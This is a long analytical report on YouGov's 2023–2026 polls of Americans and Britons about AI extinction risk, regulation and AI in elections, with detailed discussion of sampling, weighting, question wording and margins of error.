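# YouGov's 2024 polls on AI danger and regulation in the United States and Britain

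## How YouGov polls on AI, and what it found in 2023

YouGov is a polling company that began running online surveys in Britain in 2000, expanded to the United States in 2006 and now works in more than 50 countries. In 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced many people to artificial intelligence, YouGov asked Americans and Britons how much they feared the technology and whether governments should regulate it. It asked again in 2024, when both countries held national elections. The 2023 results are the baseline for judging whether worry lasted. Americans were less concerned about human extinction in 2024 than in April 2023, based on the one question about it that YouGov repeated word for word.

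### How YouGov makes a result

YouGov surveys people from an opt-in panel, which anyone may join, and rewards them for answering with points worth a small amount of money. For a probability-based panel, the pollster instead recruits members at random, usually from postal addresses. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company tries to make up for the lack of random recruitment by choosing whom it invites to each survey and by weighting the answers afterwards.

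YouGov (2026) says it chooses respondents in the United States by a procedure called sample matching. It first draws a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. These people serve only as a template and don't answer the poll. For each of them, YouGov looks for the most similar member of its panel. It measures similarity by adding up the differences between two people on characteristics such as age and education, giving more weight to the characteristics that matter more for the survey. For example, UMass Lowell (2025) reported a poll in October 2025 for which YouGov interviewed 1,165 people and matched them down to a final sample of 1,000.

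Weighting corrects some of the imbalance that remains in a sample after matching. It counts each respondent from an underrepresented group as more than one person and each respondent from an overrepresented group as less than one. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 American citizens that June, weights ranged from 0.08 to 5.7.

All this depends on an assumption that statisticians call ignorability, which is that panel members would answer the survey the same way as non-members who share all their matching characteristics. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases but concedes that it could never match on computer use, because every panel member uses a computer. This gap is relevant to polls on AI because in YouGov's April 2023 data, described below, people who use AI tools worry more about extinction than people who never use them. Americans with no internet access make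 up less than 5% of the population, so even if they were 20 points less worried than everyone else, the total would shift by only about one point. It could be a larger problem if panel members are keener on technology than other people of the same age and education, because weighting on those characteristics would not correct for it.

The margin of error is how far chance alone can move a percentage in either direction. YouGov puts it at roughly 4 points for 1,000 respondents and 2 to 2.5 points for 2,000. For a percentage near 50, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98 × √(1 + s²) / √n, where n is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of their weights, which average 1. The June 2023 poll had n = 2,000 and s = 0.627, which gives 2.6 points, the figure YouGov printed. If every respondent had counted equally, the margin would have been 2.2 points.

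The margin of error covers only chance, not the effects of wording or of who chooses to take surveys. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a research review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) concluded that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that the field lacks good tracking studies. Repeating a question in the same words at several dates partly avoids this problem, because any bias from the wording is present each time. It can also show a trend, which a question asked only once cannot do.

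YouGov also runs much shorter polls. On most weekdays it asks a large sample of panel members about three topical questions and publishes the results by the next weekday. Visitors to its website can answer too, but YouGov leaves them out of the final figures. With 20,000 respondents, the margin of error drops below one percentage point, but this overstates the gain in accuracy. YouGov weights these daily polls by age, gender, race, education and party, whereas its ordinary American surveys also weight by turnout, past presidential vote and voter registration. And if the panel is biased, a larger sample from it will not correct the bias.

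### The two American polls of April 2023

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in the development of certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported the pause, and then how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned on the extinction question, 19% very and 27% somewhat. It also found that 69% supported the pause, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it.

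The order of the questions was open to objection, because people had just read in the pause question that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity" when YouGov asked them about extinction. The extinction question also assumed that AI could end humanity. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov rebuilt the poll and ran it on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question later. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, whatever the cause. It then asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked about concern only if people had not answered "impossible". It asked the same questions about eight other causes.

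The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%, while 10% called AI extinction impossible. This is fairly good evidence that the 3 April figure did not depend on the mention of "profound risks". It is weaker evidence that the question's context makes no difference, since YouGov changed several things at once and the changes may have had opposite effects. Removing the letter should have lowered concern, while a run of questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. The poll contains a sign of the second effect. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about humanity ending. Once it named nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned about that cause alone, although humanity cannot be more likely to end from nuclear weapons than to end at all.

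AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. Below AI came an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by aliens, which suggests that the other percentages also overstate concern somewhat.

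The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran a partial replication later that month, pointed out that people might use it for how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them. Rethink Priorities (2023) instead asked about worry in daily life, and 72% worried about AI a little or not at all. In YouGov's 7–11 April poll, 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, so many people may have said they were concerned because they thought it was probable. But that question set no time limit, and respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

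Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). These two gaps probably overlap, since young people use the tools more.

### Three ways of asking about a pause

In the same rebuilt poll, YouGov tested its own wording by randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions of the pause question. In the shortest, YouGov asked only whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Another repeated the 3 April wording, which included the letter and the concerns it raised. The longest added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with great economic and social benefits. YouGov asked the shortest version again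 in June.

| Date and sample | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April, 20,810 adults | The letter | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April, a share of 1,000 citizens | Neither side's arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April, a share of 1,000 citizens | The letter | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April, a share of 1,000 citizens | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| 1–5 June, 2,000 citizens | Neither side's arguments | 56% | 20% |

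YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". The test shows that majority support did not depend on citing the letter, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error is around 6 points for each figure and 8 or 9 for the gap between two of them, so a true difference of 4 points between the short and the original wording could not be distinguished from chance.

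The larger difference is between two polls that used identical wording. Support was 69% on 3 April and 61% a few days later, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov noted that the earlier poll came just after the letter's release. The surrounding questions had also changed, as had the population, from adults to adult citizens. The circumstances of the poll seem to have mattered at least as much as the sentences YouGov varied.

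All three versions also described the same mild proposal, a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development, with no mention of who would enforce it. Firmer language drew less support in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, where 49% supported and 25% opposed a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research. AI Impacts lists the poll in its survey overview, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

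### The rest of 2023 in the United States

In the weeks after the April polls, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators for new rules. On 20–23 May YouGov polled 1,500 adult citizens for *The Economist* and asked whether government should regulate AI heavily, somewhat or not at all. 35% said heavily and 37% somewhat, 72% in total, while 8% wanted no regulation and about a fifth were not sure (Science & Enterprise, 2023). Support was similar in both parties, with 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans in favour of some or heavy regulation (YouGov, 2023).

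People satisfied with the existing rules could answer "somewhat", so the 72% does not measure demand for new rules. YouGov later asked whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it is, which is a better measure of that demand. The oldest Americans were the most likely to want heavy regulation (41% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 27% of those under 30) but the least worried about AI ending humanity. This suggests that fear of extinction was not the main reason people wanted regulation.

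At the start of June YouGov asked 2,000 people whether they agreed with a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In the same poll 42% said they never used AI tools, and another 17% did not know whether they did.

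YouGov asked the extinction question again on 20 November, using the April wording and a sample of 1,989 adults. YouGov (2023) found 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%, which was 3 points lower than on 3 April. The figure had not risen after seven months of heavy news coverage. The margin of error for the difference is a little under 3 points, and rounding could shift the difference by another point, so the fall is about as large as chance could produce.

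### Britain

YouGov's *Methodology* for Britain describes a similar process, in which YouGov invites a representative part of its panel and weights the answers by age, gender, social class, region and education. The British questions were different, though, so the British and American percentages aren't directly comparable.

The longest British series asks people to pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. When YouGov began it in 2016, 38% chose nuclear war and only 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults and found AI at 7%, level with a solar flare and well behind the bees dying out (16%). In 2023, AI rose to 17%, still far below nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) (YouGov, 2023). *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2023), a catalogue entry for the 2023 survey,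 states that YouGov interviewed 2,076 adults on 31 May and 1 June, when the Center for AI Safety's statement was in the headlines.

A rise of 10 points is far too large to be due to chance. But because respondents could name only three causes, the question measures how AI ranks among dangers, not how worried people were. The share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime barely changed, at 9% to 11%. They seem to have changed their minds more about what might cause extinction than about how likely it is.

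In the same surveys, YouGov asked whether the government should be drawing up realistic contingency plans for each threat. For AI, support rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. By mid-2023 it was 64%, about the same as for meteorites and volcanic eruptions.

In the autumn, as Britain prepared to host an international AI Safety Summit, YouGov asked people what came to mind first when they thought about AI. 18% named risks to humanity's survival, while 50% named everyday effects such as jobs. In May the figures had been 17% and 52%. Asked about AI's overall impact, 35% were pessimistic, 35% neutral and 16% optimistic.

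Only 14% of respondents trusted current and future British governments to regulate AI effectively, and 18% expected the companies developing it to act responsibly. YouGov (2023), in its archive entry for the government question dated 26 October, found that only 2% of 2,805 adults were in the most confident category. Even among people optimistic about AI, 58% lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate it.

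People wanted rules despite their low confidence. On 18–19 October YouGov ran a poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports 78% support for a global watchdog and 60% for a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. Every rule in the poll had majority support, and 74% backed making companies register large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Few respondents can have had a settled view on training runs, since 7% in YouGov's own autumn survey claimed to understand a great deal about what AI is. Part of this support is therefore probably for regulation in general.

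On 1–4 December YouGov asked 2,082 British adults about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. Of these, 43% thought it would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Half expected it to be good for businesses, and 57% expected it to be bad for workers. Fewer people were comfortable with more intelligent AI: 47% were comfortable with an AI less intelligent than the average person, 37% with one of human-level intelligence and 26% with one more intelligent than that.

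## The questions YouGov repeated in 2024

YouGov asked Americans the extinction question twice in 2024, in the same words as the year before. In March, 39% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the weeks after the November presidential election, 36% were very or somewhat concerned. Both figures are below the 46% of April 2023.

The same two polls contained three other questions that YouGov has asked more than once. The regulation question is whether AI should be more or less regulated. The future-effects question is whether the effects of AI on society "will be" positive or negative. The present-effects question is how people describe the overall effects of the internet, the smartphone and AI on society. In the table, brackets split each total into the stronger and milder answers ("very" and "somewhat" concerned, or "much" and "somewhat" more regulated), and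 dashes mark missing readings.

| Date | Sample | Extinction: concerned | Regulation: more | Future effects: negative | Present effects: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% (19+27) | – | – | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% (18+25) | – | – | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% (15+24) | 67% (41+26) | 42% | 36% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | 36% | 68% (34+34) | 34% | 28% |
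| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% (14+23) | 71% (41+30) | 40% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% (16+27) | – | 47% | – |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% (18+27) | 75% (48+27) | 46% | – |

### Concern about extinction

Chance affects both polls, so a change between them has to be larger than either poll's own margin of error to be good evidence that opinion shifted. The margin of error for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For two polls with margins of 4 points each, that is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

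The 7-point fall between April 2023 and March 2024 passes this test easily, because the April poll was so large that the margin for this pair is only about 4 points. The further 3-point fall between March and December 2024 does not pass, and neither does the 4-point fall between November 2023 and March 2024, for which the margin is a little under 5 points. The polls are therefore good evidence that concern was lower in 2024 than in April 2023, but they can't show that it fell during 2024.

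A rise in "not sure" answers can lower the concerned share without anyone becoming less worried. These answers made up roughly 13% of the total in April 2023, 10% in November and 16% in March 2024. Between November and March, the concerned and unconcerned shares both fell by a few points. Among people who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 48% in November. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the March poll, 39% of all respondents were concerned and 83% gave an opinion, so the share was 39 ÷ 83, or 47%. On this measure, 5 of the 6 points of decline came before 2024 began.

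This calculation assumes that people who aren't sure would divide like everyone else if pressed, which nobody has tested. YouGov also polled all adults in 2023 but only adult citizens in 2024. That probably matters little, since the poll of citizens on 7–11 April 2023 also gave 46%.

Concern then stayed low through the winter and rose again. YouGov (2025) reported an increase from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. That rise only just exceeds the margin, and rounding could account for one of the six points. The table also allows 21 comparisons between pairs of extinction readings, so one or two will often look significant by chance. Pooling polls gives a firmer result. The polls of December 2024 and March 2025 average 36.5%, and those of June 2025 and spring 2026 average 44%. The margin for that difference is about 4 points, so the rise is real. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the poll of 31 March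 to 2 April, concern among people with an opinion was 54%, about the same as in April 2023.

More general unease hardly changed in these two years. YouGov gave people a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. "Cautious" was chosen by 54% in March 2024, 53% in December, 54% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026, and "concerned" stayed between 46% and 49%. The later rise in concern about extinction did not come with a growing belief in superhuman AI. The share who thought that AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% a year later.

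### Four polls in one week

Between 14 and 21 March 2024, YouGov asked the future-effects question in four separate polls, each of between 1,043 and 1,145 adult citizens. The results show how much polls can differ even when opinion has had almost no time to change. The share expecting negative effects was 42% in the first poll, which is the one in the table, 47% in *AI and Employment* (2024), 44% in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), and 41% in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

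The first two polls ran on almost the same days but differ by 5 points, which is ordinary sampling error. When four polls each have a margin of about 4 points, their highest and lowest results are typically about 4 points apart, and roughly one time in twenty they are more than 7 apart. Some of the spread again comes from "not sure" answers, which ranged from 7% to 13%. Among people who gave an opinion, the four results lie between 46% and 50%.

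The choice of baseline from among these polls can therefore change the size of a trend considerably. In December 2024, YouGov reported that 59% of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally, up from 51% in March. The March figure matches the poll of 15–18 March. The poll of 14–18 March gave 44%, which would have made the increase 15 points instead of 8.

For the future-effects question it is better to average the four polls, which gives 43.5% negative with a margin of about 2 points.

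### Was December 2024 an unusual sample?

The December 2024 figure of 34% is 9.5 points below that average. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. By March 2025 the figure was back up to 40%. Nearly every question YouGov asked in all three polls shows the same dip and recovery.

| Share of Americans who | March 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
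|---|---|---|---|
| Expect negative effects on society | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| Expect negative effects on their own life | 27% | 22% | 28% |
| Want AI much more regulated | 41% | 34% | 41% |
| Feel sceptical about advances in AI | 40% | 36% | 44% |
| Distrust AI to make ethical decisions | 62% | 58% | 65% |
| Distrust AI to make unbiased decisions | 55% | 52% | 54% |
| Distrust AI to provide accurate information | 45% | 40% | 42% |
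| Are concerned about extinction | 39% | 36% | 37% |

Workers' concern about losing their job or hours to AI was also lower in December, at 28%, compared with 34% or 35% in all of YouGov's other readings between July 2023 and June 2025. But the December results are not independent evidence that the public had softened, because the same 1,110 people answered all the questions. A sample that happened to be a little keener on AI would produce all of these differences.

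YouGov changed its weighting between March and December 2024, adding the 2024 presidential vote and updating the party balance from 33% Democratic and 31% Republican to 31% Democratic and 32% Republican. This can't explain the dip, because Republicans were more negative about AI than Democrats in March 2024, so having more of them should have raised the negative share slightly. YouGov also used the same weighting in March 2025, when the figures had recovered.

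A surplus of AI users in the sample would explain only a little. In December, 59% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally, compared with 56% in March 2025, even though use was spreading. Frequent users are much more positive about AI than other people, but an extra 2 or 3 percentage points of users would lower the negative share by only about one point. The fieldwork also ran over Thanksgiving, when different people may answer surveys, but the results don't show whether this had an effect.

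Americans may really have felt better about AI for a few weeks, but the figures don't support a lasting shift in 2024 on the future-effects question, since only one poll shows it and the next mostly reverses it. On the extinction question, however, a second sample in March 2025 gave almost the same low figure as December's, so the low level was probably not peculiar to one sample.

The size of the later rise also depends on the starting point. In its article on the June 2025 poll, YouGov wrote that the share expecting negative effects on society had "steadily increased", from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. These figures are correct, but the December figure is the lowest YouGov has recorded. The June 2025 figure is 3.5 points above the average of the four March 2024 polls, which is within the margin of error. The 46% recorded in spring 2026 is also close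 to the level two years earlier.

### Demand for regulation

About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI at both dates in 2024. In a September 2024 YouGov poll about 40 industries, 72% wanted more for AI, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Few people wanted less regulation of AI (5% in March 2024 and 4% in spring 2026).

Support for more regulation was less intense in the December poll. The share choosing "much more regulated" fell from 41% to 34%, while "somewhat more" rose from 26% to 34%, so the total barely changed. By March 2025 "much more" was back at 41%. YouGov (2025) reported this increase without mentioning that it only restored the level of a year earlier. The total is therefore a more dependable figure for 2024 than the share choosing "much more".

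That total has since grown by more than the margin of error, from 67% in March 2024 to 75% in spring 2026. Most of the growth seems to come from undecided people forming an opinion. The share answering "not sure" fell from 19% in March 2024 to 14% in March 2025, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and then to 11% in spring 2026. Among people with an opinion, 83% wanted more regulation in both March 2024 and March 2025, and 85% did in spring 2026, so those who had been undecided divided much as everyone else already had.

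### The reported rise since June 2023

In its article on the March 2024 poll, YouGov said that negative views of AI had grown. It compared the 42% who expected negative effects on society with the 35% who, in June 2023, had believed AI "was having a negative effect". If that comparison were valid, it would be the main evidence that worry about AI increased after 2023.

It almost certainly compares two different questions. YouGov describes the June question as asking about "the overall effects of different technologies, including AI, on society". This is nearly the wording of the present-effects question, which YouGov also asked in March 2024, when 36% were negative. So the like-for-like change is from 35% to 36%.

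The remaining 6 points are the usual gap between the two questions. People are more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about its effects so far, and in December 2024 the gap was again 6 points (34% against 28%). In March 2024, people were also more likely to call AI's present effects neither positive nor negative (26%) than to say the same of its future effects (19%).

Views of AI's effects so far later became more negative. In a poll of 2,177 citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov found that 43% considered AI's effects on society negative and 29% positive. The list of technologies was longer than in 2024 and included computers, television and social media, so the results are not exactly comparable. But the rise from 36% is larger than the margin of error and much larger than the change between June 2023 and March 2024.

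### Age, party and use of AI

In March 2024, concern about extinction was most common among people aged 45 to 64 (48%), compared with 38% of under-30s and 33% of those aged 65 and over. The figure for under-30s is surprising because 60% of them were concerned in the rebuilt poll of April 2023. The March poll included only 155 people under 30, so the margin of error was about 10 points, and the lead-up to the question was different in April, but a 22-point gap is hard to explain by chance. If both figures are roughly right, young adults account for more than half of the national fall in concern. Concern among the oldest group was no lower than before.

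Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about extinction, at 43% and 40%. Similar shares of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (68%) also wanted more regulation. Support for more regulation varied more by age, from 54% of under-30s to 80% of those aged 65 and over.

On the future-effects question the national figure has been fairly stable, but the groups behind it have changed places.

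| Expect negative effects on society | March 2024 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 23% | 26% | 44% |
| 30–44 | 32% | 31% | 41% |
| 45–64 | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| 65 and over | 54% | 54% | 44% |
| Democrats | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| Independents | 46% | 42% | 44% |
| Republicans | 50% | 39% | 41% |

In March 2024 Republicans were 21 points more likely than Democrats to expect harm, and the gap was 18 points in two of the other polls from that week. Two years later Democrats were 10 points more likely to expect harm. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible cause, but YouGov didn't ask people for their reasons. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults also closed, mainly after March 2025. The share of under-30s who expected harm varied between 23% and 36% in the March 2024 polls, so the true rise is probably smaller than the one in the table,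 but the jump since March 2025 is well beyond the margin of error for groups of this size.

People who often use AI are more optimistic about it. In March 2025, 56% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 17% expected a negative one. Among everyone else, 19% expected a positive effect and 50% a negative one. This doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, since people who like it are also more likely to use it.

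People can be optimistic about society and still fear extinction. In December 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all Americans.

The share of people with negative views had risen to 47% by June 2025, even though the share of weekly users had grown from 28% to 32%, which by itself should have made the public slightly more positive. Among weekly users, the negative share rose from 17% to 27%, and the total implies that it also rose among everyone else, to about 56%. Some of the change among users may reflect newcomers who were less enthusiastic than the early adopters.

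### Similar questions outside the series

Three later YouGov results look like continuations of these series but come from different questions. In the best known, a poll for Yahoo of 1,770 adults on 23–27 October 2025, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. That question was about likelihood, with no time limit, whereas the extinction question is about concern, so the result can't show that worry rose from 43% in June. Android Central (2025) reported that 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% must have called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, but the overlap suggests that some people will call almost any prediction about AI "somewhat likely".

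The early 2026 poll on technology included an extinction question about "a technology" in general, and 41% were concerned. In a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative and 16% entirely or mostly positive. The negative figure is close to the 46% on the future-effects question a few weeks later, but the positive figure is about half as large (16% against 31%). In the *Economist* poll, 27% chose "equally positive and negative", and many of them would probably have picked "somewhat positive" from the other poll's list, which didn't offer that answer.

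### Britain

YouGov is not known to have repeated in 2024 the AI questions it asked Britons in 2023. In January 2025 it again asked Britons about the likely causes of human extinction, but without results from 2024, the British polls cannot show whether concern rose, fell or held steady that year.

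## One-off polls on AI rules and the 2024 elections

YouGov asked most of its 2024 questions about specific AI rules and AI's role in that year's elections only once, so the answers can't show a trend. Majorities of Americans favoured rules for AI, and about half thought AI was bad for politics. It is much less clear how much these views mattered to their votes.

### Confidence in companies and the government

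On 19–21 March 2024, YouGov asked 1,043 American citizens how confident they were that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. Of these, 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, and 61% had little or none. They had no more confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, with 26% confident and 65% having little or no confidence. Britons had similar doubts about their own governments in 2023.

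Yet in a poll that ended the day before this one began, 67% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated. The two polls interviewed different people from the same population. If 67% of that population wanted more regulation and 65% doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, at least 67 + 65 − 100 = 32% must have held both views, give or take sampling error. The true share is probably higher, because it would be that low only if everyone who didn't want more regulation also doubted the government's ability.

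These views are compatible. People can expect the government to regulate AI badly and still prefer that to leaving it to companies they trust no more than the government. They may also want tougher rules because the existing ones seem weak. YouGov also didn't specify in the regulation question who would do the regulating. It didn't ask people for their reasons, so the polls don't show which of these explanations is most common.

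In the same March poll, YouGov asked about ten things Congress could do about technology. The two least popular were regulating the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, mortgages and health care, which 60% supported, and regulating microtargeting in political advertising (aiming adverts at narrow groups of voters), which 61% supported. By comparison, 81% wanted companies to be more open about the algorithms that recommend content, and 73% wanted regular audits of algorithms for bias.

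The two proposals ranked low largely because many respondents had no opinion, 22% on high-stakes algorithms and 25% on microtargeting. Only 18% and 15% were opposed, so supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. Both proposals also used the general word "regulating", while most of the popular ones named a specific duty, such as letting users delete their data.

People can want rules for a use of AI without wanting to prohibit it. A majority (52%) thought it was at least sometimes morally acceptable to use AI to evaluate job applications, while 35% thought it never was. People were stricter about the courts, where 54% said AI should never help judges deliver verdicts.

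### Rules for AI at work

In YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2024), a poll of 1,098 citizens on 8–10 August, 56% said the government should regulate the use of AI in the workplace, 18% said it should not, and 27% were not sure. The 56% is lower than the 67% who wanted more regulation of AI in March, but the August question, unlike the March one, named the government, covered only workplaces and allowed only yes or no. Most of the gap comes from people without an opinion. Among those who had one, 76% wanted workplace rules in August, compared with 83% who wanted more regulation in March.

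Support was higher among adults under 45 (62% of under-30s and 65% of those aged 30 to 44) than among older people (49%). This reverses the pattern on regulation in general, which the oldest Americans favoured most. Many older people no longer work, and 35% of those aged 65 and over were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion, support was between 71% and 80% in every age group.

Few respondents can have been speaking from direct experience. Only 2% said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 71% said this had not happened to them or anyone they knew. Expectations may have mattered more, since 48% of employed people thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry.

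### AI in a list of 40 industries

For *Regulation of Industries* (2024), YouGov polled 2,267 citizens on 9–12 September. It showed each person a random 20 of 40 industries and asked how regulated each should be. The share choosing "much more regulated" was highest for AI, at 49%, ahead of firearms (43%), pharmaceuticals (38%) and pornography (38%). It was 23% for the technology industry as a whole. About 1,100 people rated each industry, giving a margin of error of about 4 points, so AI's 6-point lead over firearms is only just larger than chance could produce.

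AI came first because it had support in both parties and little opposition. Democrats put firearms well ahead of AI (78% against 61%). Republicans were more likely to choose "much more" for pornography (48%) than for AI (37%), and only 15% of them chose it for firearms. Among all respondents, 5% wanted less regulation of AI, compared with 20% for firearms. Of those who intended to vote for Donald Trump, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, although about half of Americans thought Trump wanted less government regulation overall.

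A list can change answers because it gives people something to compare AI with. Someone who has just rated restaurants and fashion may judge AI more severely than someone asked only about AI. The 49% in September was higher, by more than the margin of error, than the 41% in March and 34% in December, when YouGov asked about AI alone. But among people with an opinion, about 84% wanted more regulation in September, almost the same as in March, so the difference was mainly in how strongly they wanted it.

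YouGov's results for the technology industry cast doubt on the idea that asking about industries in a list makes people want more regulation of all of them. YouGov asked about technology on its own in March and as part of the list in September. The share choosing "much more" regulation went from 20% to 23%, and the total wanting more went from 58% to 53%, both within the margin of error. A list could still make people want more regulation of AI and less of other industries. "Technology" may also have had a narrower meaning in a list that included AI, social media and internet services as separate items. To settle the matter, YouGov would have to split one sample at random, asking half about AI on its own and half about AI as part of the list.

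Other questions in a poll may influence answers in a similar way. In an article on two polls from August 2023, YouGov reported that 78% of Americans wanted AI to be much or somewhat more regulated, 11 points more than in March 2024. The difference is well beyond the margin of error, so demand for regulation may have fallen after the summer of 2023. But in August YouGov had also asked people how concerned they were about 15 possible harms from AI. If the same people answered the regulation question afterwards, the list of harms could have raised the figure.

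### AI and American politics

In the poll of 14–18 March 2024, YouGov asked whether AI had had a more positive or more negative effect on each of ten sectors. Respondents rated its effect on politics worst, with 50% calling it negative (31% "very negative") and 14% positive. The media were next, at 45% negative, and no other sector was above 33%. For health care and manufacturing, positive answers clearly outnumbered negative ones.

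This question, asked nearly eight months before the presidential election, was about effects people thought AI had already had. Most respondents can't have had much direct evidence. Some may have been thinking of particular fakes in the news, and others may think badly of politics and expect any new technology to make it worse. The poll doesn't separate these possibilities.

The Polarization Research Lab, a group of political scientists at three American universities, instead asked how people expected AI to affect future elections. In the lab's *Path to 2024*, about half of Americans (49.8%) expected AI to harm the safety of elections, and about half (50.1%) expected it to make elections less civil, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Dartmouth's *Americans Think AI Will Harm Privacy and Elections* reports that the lab surveyed more than 2,900 people in March through YouGov's platform,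 and that 20% thought AI would make elections better.

The two March surveys had very similar results, but both used YouGov's panel, so any bias in the panel would affect both. In the lab's survey, more people worried about AI harming personal privacy (65%) than about its effect on elections.

In a daily poll on September 19, YouGov asked 3,338 adults about three rules for deceptive AI-made material, such as deepfakes (audio, video or images that pass for a real person).

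| Proposed rule | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites must remove or label deceptive election material within three days of a complaint | 65% | 12% | 22% |
| Political adverts must label deceptive AI-made material | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| No one may knowingly share deceptive election material in the months before and after an election | 57% | 20% | 23% |

The proposals closely resemble three laws on election deepfakes that California's governor signed on 17 September, two days before the poll. Those laws cover labels on political adverts, the knowing distribution of deceptive election material, and the duty of large platforms to remove or label such material within 72 hours of a report. YouGov didn't mention California in its questions, so the link is an inference from the timing and content.

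All three rules had majority support in YouGov (2024). The outright ban had the least, at 57%, compared with 62% for labelling adverts and 65% for the rule for websites. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the 5-point gap between the ban and labelling is probably real. The website rule had the fewest opponents, perhaps because it puts the burden on companies and lets them choose between removing a fake and labelling it.

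These figures probably overstate how many people would support an actual law. Every question described the material as "deceptive", so respondents did not have to consider who would decide what was deceptive or whether the rule would apply to satire. Opponents of such laws usually focus on those two issues.

### Comparison with August 2023

A year earlier, in August 2023, YouGov had already found that more Americans were very concerned about the spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes (60%) than about any other AI issue in the poll. The spread of political propaganda was next at 55%, followed by privacy (54%), the manipulation of human behaviour (53%) and job losses (50%). At least two-thirds were somewhat or very concerned about each of the 15 issues, so the "very concerned" share is more useful for ranking them.

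YouGov is not known to have asked about this list again in 2024, so the list can't show whether concern about deepfakes grew before the elections. But a second August 2023 poll asked whether 20 uses of AI are always, sometimes or never morally acceptable, and YouGov appears to have repeated that question on 19–21 March 2024. The table shows the five uses that at least half of Americans said were never acceptable in 2023.

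| Use of AI | Never acceptable, August 2023 | Never acceptable, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating deepfakes in journalism | 63% | 69% |
| Impersonating someone's voice or appearance | 59% | 69% |
| Creating persuasive political propaganda | 57% | 59% |
| Genetically engineering human embryos | 55% | 57% |
| Determining college admissions | 54% | 60% |

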